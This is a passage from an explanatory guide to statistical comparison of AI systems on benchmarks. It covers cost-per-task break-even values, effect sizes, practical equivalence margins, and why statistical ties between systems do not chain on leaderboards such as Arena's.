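Suppose B costs $1 per attempted task and A costs twice as much. Over 500 tasks, A costs an extra $500 and solves 15 more, so each additional solved task costs $33.33. A is the better buy if a solved task is worth more than that to the buyer, assuming that a failed attempt costs nothing beyond its price. The break-even value is the difference in price divided by the difference in success rate:

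| A's lead over B | Extra tasks solved | A is worth buying if a solved task is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1 | $500 |
| 3 points | 15 | $33.33 |
| 15 points | 75 | $6.67 |

A ranks first and B second in every row. Cost per solved task, another common measure, can mislead here. A buyer who gains $100 from every solved task would be better off with A, even though A costs $2.47 per solved task and B costs $1.28.

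A's lead is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of −2 to 8 points. The break-even value of a solved task would be $12.50 if the lead were 8 points, but if it were zero or negative, A wouldn't be worth the extra money at any value. A buyer who values a solved task at $40 should lean towards A, but a longer test could easily change that.

A ranking is sometimes enough to choose by, even with two criteria. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents in November, Neon scored 59 at $6.86 per task. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both scored 58, at $12.61 and $15.47. Neon scored higher and cost less, so a buyer who cared only about score and price didn't need to know the size of either gap. If two models have equal scores, that buyer only needs to know which is cheaper. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on an earlier version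 of the Intelligence Index. Argon cost $1.99 per task at a launch discount and Astra cost $3.26, but Argon's full price was $3.98, so Astra would become the better buy when the discount ended.

The size of the gap matters when one system is better and the other cheaper. In late October, Carbon scored 59 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55, but Carbon cost about six times as much per task. A buyer would have to work out what four index points are worth, which is harder than valuing 15 solved tasks. The same problem arises when the trade-off is with speed or safety.

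### What ranks gain

Discarding information is an advantage when that information is misleading or impossible to compare. For example, ranks have no units. The evaluma tutorial compares 14 image models on 19 tasks that use satellite and similar data. Several tasks use a measure of overlap, for which higher is better, while one uses an average error, for which lower is better. Averaging the raw numbers would make no sense, so the tutorial first rescales each task's results to run from 0 to 1. Ranking the models within each task requires knowing only whether higher or lower scores are better.

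Ranks also stay the same under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores, so we can say that system A came first without deciding whether percentages or log-odds are the right scale. For example, on a single level of ARC-AGI-3, squaring the ratio of human to AI actions changes the scores but not the order of the systems.

As the example of systems X and Y showed, this protection doesn't cover a recoding done before averaging, so squaring the ratio on each level can change which system has the higher overall score.

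Ranking also limits the effect of outliers. To set the human baseline for an ARC-AGI-3 level, the organisers sort the people who completed it by number of actions and use the count of the upper-median performer, who is third when five people finish. If those five took 18, 20, 22, 25 and 400 actions, the baseline would be 22, whereas the mean would be 97. Replacing 400 with 4,000 would raise the mean to 817 but leave the baseline at 22.

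Statistical tests can use ranks in the same way. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference between two models on each dataset, ranks the differences by size while ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks in each model's favour. It doesn't require the differences to follow a bell curve. In evaluma's simulation, the top model beat the third-placed one on all ten datasets. If each direction were equally likely, the chance of ten results in the same direction would be 2/2¹⁰, so the p-value was 0.002. Leads a tenth as large would have produced the same p-value. The top model's mean lead over the last-placed model was larger, at 0.228 against 0.171, but the p-value rose to 0.004 because the last-placed model was narrowly ahead on one dataset. Unlike a simple count of wins, the test assumes that differences on separate datasets are comparable in size.

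Resistance to outliers is harmful when the outliers are real and have serious consequences. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, predicted California house values with a linear regression and with a decision tree, which predicts from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. They compared the two on 50,000 random samples of 2,000 areas each. The root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was about $200,000 for the regression and $74,000 for the tree.

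Within each sample, they estimated the errors by cross-validation, which tests a method on data held back from its training. The regression had the lower estimated error in about two-thirds of the samples. But its average estimated squared error was about seven times the tree's, so its errors must have been enormous in a minority of samples. Averaging the estimated errors would lead to the correct choice, the tree, but counting first places would favor the regression.

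## Measuring the size of a difference

A solved 405 of the 500 tasks and B solved 390. There are several ways to turn those counts into an effect size, so anyone reporting one has to choose a measure. In these formulas, *p* is A's success rate (0.81) and *q* is B's (0.78).

| Measure | Formula | A against B | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | *p* − *q* | 3 points | −2.0 to 8.0 points |
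| Error reduction | (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*) | 13.6% fewer failures | 10% more to 32% fewer |
| Odds ratio | [*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [*q*/(1 − *q*)] | 1.20 | 0.88 to 1.64 |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √*p* − 2 arcsin √*q* | 0.07 | −0.05 to 0.20 |

The simplest measure is the difference in success rates, also called the risk difference. A solves 3 more tasks in every hundred than B. A failed 95 tasks and B failed 110, which is an error reduction of 13.6%. A's odds (tasks solved divided by tasks failed) are 405/95, or 4.26, and B's are 3.55, so the odds ratio is 1.20.

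Cohen's h is the difference between the two rates after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Its main advantage is its simple standard error. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their internal representations, gives this error as √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), regardless of the two rates. For two tests of 500 tasks each, the standard error is 0.063.

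All four intervals include the value that means no difference, which is 1 for the odds ratio and 0 for the other measures. The same result sounds more impressive as "13.6% fewer failures" than as "3 points higher". Readers can also easily mistake "3.8% more tasks solved" (405 against 390) for a gap of 3.8 percentage points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends giving the absolute effect in natural units, the relative effect where it helps, and a confidence interval for the difference.

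When two systems attempt the same tasks, some researchers use "odds ratio" for a different quantity. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests how well language models handle individual characters, divides the number of tasks that only model A solved by the number that only model B solved. The total number of tasks each model solved doesn't determine this ratio. For the same totals, it would be 1.16 if A alone solved 110 tasks and B alone solved 95, but 2 if A alone solved 30 and B alone solved 15.

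### When the measures disagree

These measures can disagree about which of two improvements is larger.

| Improvement | Difference | Error reduction | Odds ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 10 points | 11.1% | 2.25 | 0.28 |
| 60% to 65% | 5 points | 12.5% | 1.24 | 0.10 |
| 97% to 99% | 2 points | 66.7% | 3.06 | 0.15 |

Each of the four columns puts the improvements in a different order. The right choice depends on what the reader wants to know.

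The difference in success rates measures how much more work gets done. Someone with 1,000 tasks gets 50 more done after an improvement from 60% to 65%, but 20 more after an improvement from 97% to 99%. This measure treats the score as a count of solved tasks, which is on a ratio scale, and requires no assumptions about ability.

Error reduction is a more useful measure when a single failure ruins a longer job. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent. A system that gets 97% of steps right completes 54% of such jobs, and one that gets 99% right completes 82%. Going from 60% to 65% per step makes almost no practical difference, because a system at either level completes fewer than one job in 5,000.

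However, error reduction is unreliable near the top of the scale, where it depends on very few failures. On 500 tasks, scores of 97% and 99% correspond to 15 and 5 failures. That is an error reduction of 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 88%. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when scores are high. If 1% of the tasks have a wrong answer key and both systems fail them, the rate of genuine failures falls from 2% to zero, a reduction of 100% instead of 67%.

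The odds ratio is a natural choice for comparing ability. In a Rasch model, the gap in ability between two systems is the logarithm of their odds ratio on any single task, easy or hard. Ratings fitted to pairwise votes, such as Arena's, rest on a similar idea. But the odds ratio for a whole benchmark also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose one system solves 20% of the hard tasks and 80% of the easy ones, while a better one solves 50% and 94%. The odds ratio is about 4 in both groups. If half the tasks are hard, the overall scores are 50% and 72%, which gives an odds ratio of only 2.6.

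Cohen's h is convenient for working out how many tasks a test needs. If the true success rates were 81% and 78%, a test would need about 2,800 tasks per system to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Researchers also use h to label the size of an effect, but their cutoffs vary. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) follows Cohen in treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), which compares physics students in the United States and South Africa, calls anything from 0.2 to 0.5 moderate. C's 15-point lead over D has an h of 0.32, so it could be called "small" or "moderate". Cohen advised researchers to avoid such labels if their own field offered a better guide.

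### Standardized differences

Many scores are marks or ratings instead of successes and failures. For these, researchers often report Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two means by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual results vary:

*d* = (mean of system 1 − mean of system 2) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of both systems' results. Because *d* has no unit, readers can use it to compare studies that used different scales. *Meta-Analytic Methodology for Basic Research* gives pain scores as an example of results with no common unit. Multiplying all the marks by ten, or adding 100 to them, leaves *d* unchanged, so *d* requires only an interval scale.

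The drawback is that *d* depends on how much marks vary across tasks. Suppose one system averages 5 marks more than another on two benchmarks, each marked out of 100. On a benchmark of similar tasks, the marks have a standard deviation of 10, so *d* is 0.5. On a benchmark that mixes trivial tasks with very hard ones, the standard deviation is 25, so *d* is 0.2. By Cohen's labels, the same 5-mark lead is "medium" on the first benchmark and "small" on the second. A *d* of 0.5 would mean a lead of 5 marks on the first benchmark but 12.5 on the second.

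Researchers also have to choose which standard deviation to use. Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020), in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, discuss a version for repeated measurements that divides by the standard deviation of the differences. If both sets of results have standard deviation *σ* and their correlation is *r*, the standard deviation of the differences is

√(2*σ*²(1 − *r*))

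If two systems' scores across tasks have a correlation of 0.98 and the same standard deviation *σ*, the standard deviation of their per-task differences is only a fifth of *σ*. The same difference in mean scores could therefore give an effect size of 0.1 when divided by *σ* and 0.5 when divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

Values of *d* can be extreme when results hardly vary. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models need external tools, reports a *d* above 30. The value is this large because the three runs of each condition gave almost identical results, and the paper warns against reading it as a conventional effect size. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026), which compares two ways of building maps from sensor readings, reports values from 4.6 to 14.9, which are large for a similar reason.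 It also gives the raw differences and notes that Cohen's labels came from studies of people, who vary much more.

Standardizing doesn't always make studies more comparable. *Under my umbrella* shows that converting raw differences on rating scales to *d* can increase or decrease how much results vary between studies. Caldwell and Vigotsky accept that standardized differences can be useful, especially for combining studies, but recommend interpreting effects in their original units when possible. For two systems on one benchmark, the original units are already available.

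### Effect sizes for ordinal data

A mean difference and *d* both assume that the steps between ratings are equal, but other effect sizes need only the order of the ratings. *Non Parametric Effect Sizes* describes one method that compares every result from one group with every result from the other. Suppose a judge rates four answers from one system 8, 7, 7 and 5 out of 10, and four answers from a rival 7, 6, 5 and 4. Of the 16 pairs, the first system's answer is rated higher in 11, the same in 3 and lower in 2.

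The probability of superiority is the share of duels won, counting a draw as half a win. Cliff's delta, named after the psychologist Norman Cliff, is the share won minus the share lost:

- probability of superiority = (11 + 1.5) / 16 = 0.78
- Cliff's delta = (11 − 2) / 16 = 0.56

Cliff's delta is twice the probability of superiority, minus 1. It runs from −1, when one system loses every pairwise comparison, to 1, when it wins them all. Squaring the ratings or replacing them with letter grades in the same order would change neither figure, so both are meaningful effect sizes for ordinal ratings.

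The 3-point gap between A and B is itself a Cliff's delta. If someone picks one of A's results and one of B's at random, the chance that A solved its task and B failed is 0.81 × 0.22, or 0.178. The chance of the reverse is 0.19 × 0.78, or 0.148. The difference is 0.03.

According to Feng and Cliff, ordinal methods can also be better than the usual t-test at detecting differences in ordinal data. *Ordinal Probability Effect Measures for Group Comparisons in Multinomial Cumulative Link Models* (Agresti and Kateri, 2017) shows how to adjust the probability of superiority for other variables, which for AI ratings might include the topic of the prompt or the judge who rated the answer.

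Cliff's delta doesn't reflect how far apart the scores are. It is 1 if one system's answers all get 6 and the other's all get 5, and it is still 1 if they get 10 and 1. The result also depends on how the scores are paired. A system that scores one mark more than another on every task wins every comparison when both are scored on the same task. If the tasks vary widely in difficulty, it wins only slightly more than half of the comparisons when each system's score comes from a randomly chosen task.

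The verbal labels for delta are no more consistent than those for h. *Wasserstein distributional distance and linear programming convergence planning*, a study of water quality, calls a delta large from 0.474 upward. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of copyright and AI, sets that threshold at 0.8. The 0.56 in the example would be "large" by the first threshold and "medium" in the second study.

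### Statistical and practical significance

A difference is practically significant if it is large enough to matter for a decision. Statistical significance, by contrast, depends partly on the amount of data. With about 77,000 tasks per system, a lead of 0.5 points would be statistically significant.

In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) compare two classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. The classifiers' accuracy on a hepatitis dataset differed by less than 1 point. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 measurements and 0.048 with all 100, so the difference became "significant" although it was still tiny. Benavoli and colleagues argue that no two classifiers are exactly equal, so a large enough test will nearly always find a difference.

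The remedy is to compare the confidence interval with a practical margin, the smallest difference that would matter for the purpose at hand. Evaluators should fix the margin before they see the results. If the whole interval lies above the margin, the lead is large enough to matter. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the systems are practically equivalent. Otherwise, the data don't settle the matter. Here are five results with a margin of 2 points:

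| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Practical conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 points | −2.0 to 8.0 | No | Undecided |
| C over D | 15 points | 9.3 to 20.7 | Yes | Large enough to matter |
| 99% over 97%, 500 tasks each | 2 points | 0.3 to 3.7 | Yes | Undecided |
| Very long test | 0.5 points | 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes | Practically equivalent |
| Very long test | 0.1 points | −0.3 to 0.5 | No | Practically equivalent |

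Huang uses a more lenient rule. The interval must exclude zero, but only the observed gap has to reach the margin. The lead of 99% over 97% would pass, although the true gap could be as small as 0.3 points.

*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, provides a real example of differences that were statistically significant but unimportant. Four of the 12 models tested for equivalence had significantly different scores in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points. The researchers had set an equivalence margin of 10 points, to match the tolerance they used when grouping puzzles by difficulty, so they counted the two versions as practically equivalent.

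The usual test of equivalence consists of two one-sided tests, one for whether the difference is above the lower margin and one for whether it is below the upper margin. If each test allows a 5% error rate, both pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins. For A and B, that interval runs from −1.2 to 7.2 points, so the results don't support a claim of equivalence with margins of ±2 points.

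Claims of equivalence need a lot of data. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two methods of compressing the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. The average scores were 74.28% and 73.70%, but the compressed models disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. Singh calculates that, if the true difference is zero, 2,730 problems would give an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within 2 points. That number is too low, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. The chance with 2,730 problems is about 60%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,800. Halving the margin quadruples the number of problems needed.

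### Setting the practical margin

The cost of switching often gives a clear margin. Suppose moving from B to A costs $2,000 in staff time, the buyer has 10,000 tasks, and each additional solved task is worth $10. The switch pays for itself if A solves 200 more tasks, so the margin is 200/10,000, or 2 percentage points. Huang uses 2 points as a default when no specific cost is available. evaluma's tutorial suggests a robotics team might tolerate 5 points, while a medical-imaging system might require 1 point or less.

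For ratings, a sensible equivalence margin is the smallest difference people would notice. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two systems for adjusting sound, using human ratings on a 5-point scale and a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which is within that margin, so the researchers concluded that the systems were practically equivalent. A common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, would have given a margin of 0.44. Testing which differences listeners can hear would give a firmer basis for the margin than either number.

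Evaluators can also base a margin on how much scores vary when the model stays the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks for AI agents, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher with unlimited computing resources than under the strictest limits. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads below 3 points until the test configurations are documented and matched.

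A margin of this kind shows how far to trust a published gap, but not how much the gap matters in practice. Averaging more runs would reduce the random variation, but the buyer in the switching example would still need a 2-point gap to break even. More runs also wouldn't remove the effect of giving one system a more powerful server.

### Are margins arbitrary?

One objection to practical margins is that nobody can prove 2 points is right and 3 is wrong. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), which uses a margin of 1 point, concedes that there are "no uniquely correct limits". Researchers could also manipulate the result by choosing the margin after seeing the data, such as setting it at 8 points so that they can declare A and B equivalent.

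Fixing the margin in advance prevents that kind of manipulation. Some researchers instead report the smallest margin their data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what language models can report about their own computation. This avoids choosing a margin, but the result is only an upper limit on the size of the effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) says this about its own margins, and treats a result as inconclusive if the limit is larger than a defensible margin.

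A comparison without a margin still involves arbitrary choices, because the result of a significance test depends on a conventional cutoff and on how many tasks the evaluator had the resources to run. A margin at least has a practical meaning that readers can dispute, and they can apply a different margin if the report includes the interval.

It also helps to check whether the conclusion depends on the exact margin. The evaluma tutorial recommends repeating the analysis with half and double the chosen value. It uses a Bayesian analysis, as do Benavoli and colleagues, which gives a probability for each possible conclusion. For A and B, assuming that all gaps were equally plausible before the test, the probabilities are roughly:

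| Margin | A better by more than the margin | Practically equivalent | B better by more than the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 2 points | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 points | 35% | 65% | Less than 1% |

The choice of margin is a problem for comparing A and B, because the most likely conclusion changes between 2 and 4 points and no conclusion reaches 95% at any of the three margins. It hardly affects the comparison of C and D, because C's lead is large enough to matter at all three.

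Benavoli and colleagues made 540 comparisons between pairs of classifiers, using 54 datasets and a margin of 1 point. Of the 199 statistically significant differences, 142 were more than 95% likely to exceed the margin, 6 were more than 95% likely to be within it, and 51 were undecided. Of the 341 non-significant differences, only 74 were more than 95% likely to be within the margin, so treating "not significant" as "equivalent" would have been unjustified in most cases.

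### What researchers report

Many AI papers still give readers too little information to make these judgments. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Reporting has improved in machine learning on graphs, which represent networks such as molecules or social connections. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) counted papers that gave standard deviations for more than 30% of their results. The share rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since. But readers may still have to calculate a confidence interval for the gap between two methods themselves, because a standard deviation for each method does not provide one.

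*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found significance tests in 46 of 101 studies, and only 28 of those 46 adjusted for running several tests. The median number of tests was 24. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, 24 unadjusted tests would have a 71% chance of producing at least one false positive.

Practical margins seem even rarer. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and five reported too little for a numerical assessment.

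*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a tool that emphasises effect sizes and confidence intervals for differences. The tool still offers p-values because many journals, conferences and researchers expect them.

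## Why ties between systems do not chain

Suppose someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube's worth of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more, so the last contains five. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last. The example comes from Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956).

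A relation chains, or is transitive, if it holds between *x* and *z* whenever it holds between *x* and *y* and between *y* and *z*. If indifference were transitive, 400 steps of indifference would make the first and last cups equally good. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, compares this to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

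The economist Wallace Armstrong argued in 1939 that indifference need not be transitive. Aggio (2025), in *Um desenvolvimento desviante na teoria da escolha*, a history of the idea, quotes his example of a meal of bread and cheese. Someone might not mind swapping a little cheese for bread at any single step, yet like the final combination more or less than the first. Armstrong attributed this to people's limited ability to tell similar things apart. He was objecting to a theory of consumer choice that grouped options into sets of equally good ones, which makes sense only if indifference is transitive.

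In *On Nontransitive Indifference*, Roberts (1969) considers the indifference that researchers observe to be typically intransitive. Intransitivity also occurs with statistical ties on a leaderboard.

### Two ties and a win

Two systems are statistically tied if we cannot distinguish the difference between their scores from zero. One way to find ties is to divide each gap by its standard error, which gives *z*. A gap is significant at the usual 5% level if *z* is above 1.96. In this section, one system "beats" another if its lead is significant.

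| Pair | Gap | Standard error of the gap | *z* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 points | 2.6 points | 1.2 | Tie |
| B and C | 3 points | 2.7 points | 1.1 | Tie |
| A and C | 6 points | 2.6 points | 2.3 | A beats C |
| C and D | 15 points | 2.9 points | 5.1 | C beats D |

A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead over C runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points. The gap between A and C is easier to detect because it is twice as large as the other two gaps but has about the same standard error.

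These results don't contradict each other, because a tie is not a finding that two systems are equal.

A stricter standard that allows for six tests, one for each pair of the four systems, would require a *z* of about 2.64, and A and C would then tie as well. But if the scores stayed the same, about 660 tasks per system would be enough for A to beat C under that standard, and the other two pairs would still tie.

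### Weak orders, semiorders and interval orders

An ordinary ranking is a weak order, in which both wins and ties chain. Two other kinds of order allow ties that don't.

| Kind of order | When *x* beats *y* | Do wins chain? | Do ties chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak order | *x* has a higher number | Yes | Yes |
| Semiorder | *x*'s number is higher by more than a fixed threshold | Yes | Not always |
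| Interval order | *x*'s whole interval lies above *y*'s | Yes | Not always |

Luce introduced semiorders to describe preferences like the coffee drinker's. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified Luce's axioms to three, which apply to any systems *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*:

1. No system beats itself.
2. If *w* beats *x* and *y* beats *z*, then *w* beats *z* or *y* beats *x*.
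3. If *w* beats *x* and *x* beats *y*, then *w* beats *z* or *z* beats *y*.

The second and third axioms are easier to understand with a fixed threshold, such as 5 points. In the second, the higher-scoring of the two winners must lead both losers by more than 5 points. In the third, *w* is more than 10 points above *y*, so *z* can't be within 5 points of both.

The axioms also imply that wins chain. Suppose *w* beats *x* and *x* beats *z*. By the second axiom, either *w* beats *z* or *x* beats itself, and the first axiom rules out the latter.

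Scott and Suppes proved that, for a finite list, the axioms describe exactly the patterns that a fixed threshold can produce. A relation is a semiorder if and only if someone can assign each system a number *u* such that

*x* beats *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + *δ*

where *δ* is a fixed positive threshold. Luce had allowed the threshold to vary with the level of *u*, but Scott and Suppes showed that a single threshold is always enough. In the invented leaderboard, the scores themselves can serve as *u*, with a threshold of 5 points. A leads C by 6 points, and A, B and C all lead D by at least 15, while the other two gaps are only 3. A leaderboard could therefore print the scores with the note "treat gaps of up to 5 points as ties", and readers could work out all six results.

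### What wins and ties reveal about the scores

A reader can work out the order of the four systems without their scores, just from which systems beat which. Scott and Suppes place *x* at least as high as *y* if every system that beats *x* also beats *y*, and *x* beats every system that *y* beats. Nothing beats A or B, but A beats C and B doesn't, so A goes above B. B and C both beat only D, but A beats C but not B, so B goes above C. The resulting order is A, B, C, D, the same as by score. This order is not extra evidence that A would do better than B on new tasks, because it comes from the same 500 results.

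The sizes of the gaps are harder to recover. The method in Scott and Suppes' proof assigns D 0, C 2, B 2.33 and A 3.25, with a threshold of 1. These numbers reproduce every win and tie, but A leads B by 0.92 and B leads C by 0.33, when both leads were 3 points on the benchmark. Many other sets of numbers would reproduce the same wins and ties.

Wins and ties contain some information about the size of the gaps between systems, which a plain ranking does not. C beats D while A only ties with B, so under a fixed threshold C's lead over D must be larger than A's lead over B.

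Economists disagreed about how much this kind of inference can show. According to Aggio, Armstrong held that people could measure utility much as they measure distance. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who had written about intransitive indifference in 1936, objected that thresholds alone don't imply this. Armstrong replied that his conclusion also rested on other facts about preferences. The wins and ties among the four systems support Georgescu-Roegen's objection because they are compatible with many different spacings.

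### Overlapping confidence intervals

Many people call two systems tied if their confidence intervals overlap. A's 95% interval runs from 77.6% to 84.4% and C's from 71.2% to 78.8%, so A and C would count as tied, although the difference between them was significant in the test.

The two methods require gaps of different sizes. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, then:

- the intervals don't overlap if the gap is larger than 1.96(*s*₁ + *s*₂)
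- the test is significant if the gap is larger than 1.96√(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

For A and C, the first threshold is 7.2 points and the second is 5.1. Their gap of 6 points falls between the two.

The overlap rule is stricter because it allows for A's score being too high and C's being too low, both by the full margin of error. Independent errors that large are unlikely to occur together. When the standard errors are equal, the gap needed under the overlap rule is 1.41 times the gap needed under the test. If two systems were equally good, their intervals would fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, while the test would give a false positive 5% of the time. So although intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference, two systems can't be called tied just because their intervals overlap.

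With 500 tasks, the intervals of A, B and C all overlap one another, so these ties happen to chain. But that depends on the length of the test. Here are the intervals if each system had attempted 1,000 tasks and got the same percentage right:

| System | 95% interval with 500 tasks | 95% interval with 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 77.6% to 84.4% | 78.6% to 83.4% |
| B | 74.4% to 81.6% | 75.4% to 80.6% |
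| C | 71.2% to 78.8% | 72.3% to 77.7% |
| D | 55.7% to 64.3% | 57.0% to 63.0% |

With 1,000 tasks, A's and C's intervals no longer overlap, but B's overlaps both, so the overlap rule now has the same problem as the test.

### Intervals of different widths

If all the intervals are equally wide, the overlap rule produces a semiorder, with the width as the threshold. But the widths often differ, because evaluators have more data on some systems than on others. In the snapshot of Arena's table described earlier, the leading model had about a fifth as many votes as the runner-up and a margin of error twice as wide.

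Suppose A, B and C have each attempted 5,000 tasks, with the same percentages as before. Their intervals are now too narrow to overlap, so A beats B and B beats C. A new system, E, has attempted only 50 tasks and solved 39, or 78%. Its interval runs from 66.5% to 89.5%, so it ties with all three.

| System | Tasks attempted | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 81% | 79.9% to 82.1% |
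| B | 5,000 | 78% | 76.9% to 79.1% |
| C | 5,000 | 75% | 73.8% to 76.2% |
| E | 50 | 78% | 66.5% to 89.5% |

This pattern breaks the third axiom, since A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat E and E doesn't beat C. It is still an interval order, because interval orders only have to satisfy the first two axioms. In *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity*, Alexandrie (2023) credits Peter Fishburn with introducing interval orders in 1970. A leaderboard with unequal intervals can't replace them with one threshold for the whole list, so it has to print an interval for each system.

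Significance tests on samples of different sizes may not even produce an interval order. Suppose F and G each attempt 100 tasks and solve 57% and 43%, while H and I each attempt 10,000 and solve 51% and 49%. F beats G (*z* = 2.0) and H beats I (*z* = 2.8). But F's 8-point lead over I is not significant, and neither is H's 8-point lead over G (both *z* = 1.6), which breaks the second axiom. Wins still chain, but a single interval for each system can't represent these results, so readers would need the result for each pair.

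In paired tests, the lead needed for significance can also differ from pair to pair, even when every system attempts the same tasks. If A solved every task that B solved plus 15 more, the p-value would be about 0.00006. If B solved 70 tasks that C missed and C solved 55 that B missed, B's lead would also be 15 tasks, but the p-value would be about 0.2.

### Ranks cannot show these ties

Leaderboards often try to show ties by giving tied systems the same rank. This can't work for A, B and C:

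1. Systems that tie should have the same rank, and systems that don't tie should have different ranks.
2. A ties with B, so A and B should have the same rank.
3. B ties with C, so B and C should have the same rank.
4. A and C would then have the same rank, but A beats C.

Any set of ranks therefore gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. The rule determines which one:

| Rule for a system's rank | A | B | C | D | What goes wrong |
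|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its place when sorted by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Separates A from B and B from C |
| One plus the number of systems significantly better | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Separates B from C |
| One plus the number of systems it doesn't significantly beat | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Separates A from B |
| The same rank for everyone linked by ties | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Hides A's win over C |

The second rule makes B look closer to A than to C, although both gaps are 3 points. The third rule is just as defensible, but it groups B with C instead. B's place depends on whether the organisers count losses or failures to win.

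The fourth rule can cause larger errors on a long list. In Luce's example, it would give all 401 cups the same rank, including the two where the drinker clearly prefers one to the other.

### From shared ranks to rank spreads

Arena used to rank models by a rule similar to the second one, but with confidence intervals instead of tests. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own. Scale AI's leaderboard uses the same rule. LMArena later called this the "optimistic" rank, since it is the rank the model would have if its true rating were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom.

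The optimistic rank favoured models with few results, such as newly added ones. Suppose D had attempted only 20 tasks and solved 12. Its score would still be 60%, but its interval would run from about 38.5% to 81.5%. No other system's interval lies entirely above D's, so D would share first place with A, B and C. If D had the same success rate over 500 tasks, it would rank fourth.

LMArena replaced this rank with two pieces of information. The raw rank is the model's place when the models are sorted by rating. The rank spread runs from a best rank to a worst rank:

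- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower endpoint is above this model's upper endpoint
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper endpoint is above this model's lower endpoint

LMArena said the new method is easier to interpret, reflects uncertainty more accurately and gives the optimistic and pessimistic ranks equal emphasis. The method was based partly on suggestions from users. LMArena, now called Arena, still uses the same formulas.

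Applied to the invented leaderboard, they give these results:

| System | Raw rank | Spread with 500 tasks | Spread with 1,000 tasks | Spread if D had only 20 tasks and the others 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 to 4 |

The last column shows the advantage of the new method. D's best rank is still 1, but its raw and worst ranks are both 4, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a proven leader. The column also shows that one uncertain score can widen every other system's spread of ranks.

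Arena also treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a looser rule than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. With 1,000 tasks, the spreads of A and C both include second place, so A and C would count as tied even though A's whole confidence interval lies above C's. The spreads overlap because A could be second if B is really the best, and C could be second if B is really worse than C. Ratings and their intervals are therefore better than rank spreads for comparing two particular models.

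Rank spreads don't make ties chain either. They are also intervals, so one model's spread can overlap two others that don't overlap each other.

### Critical-difference diagrams

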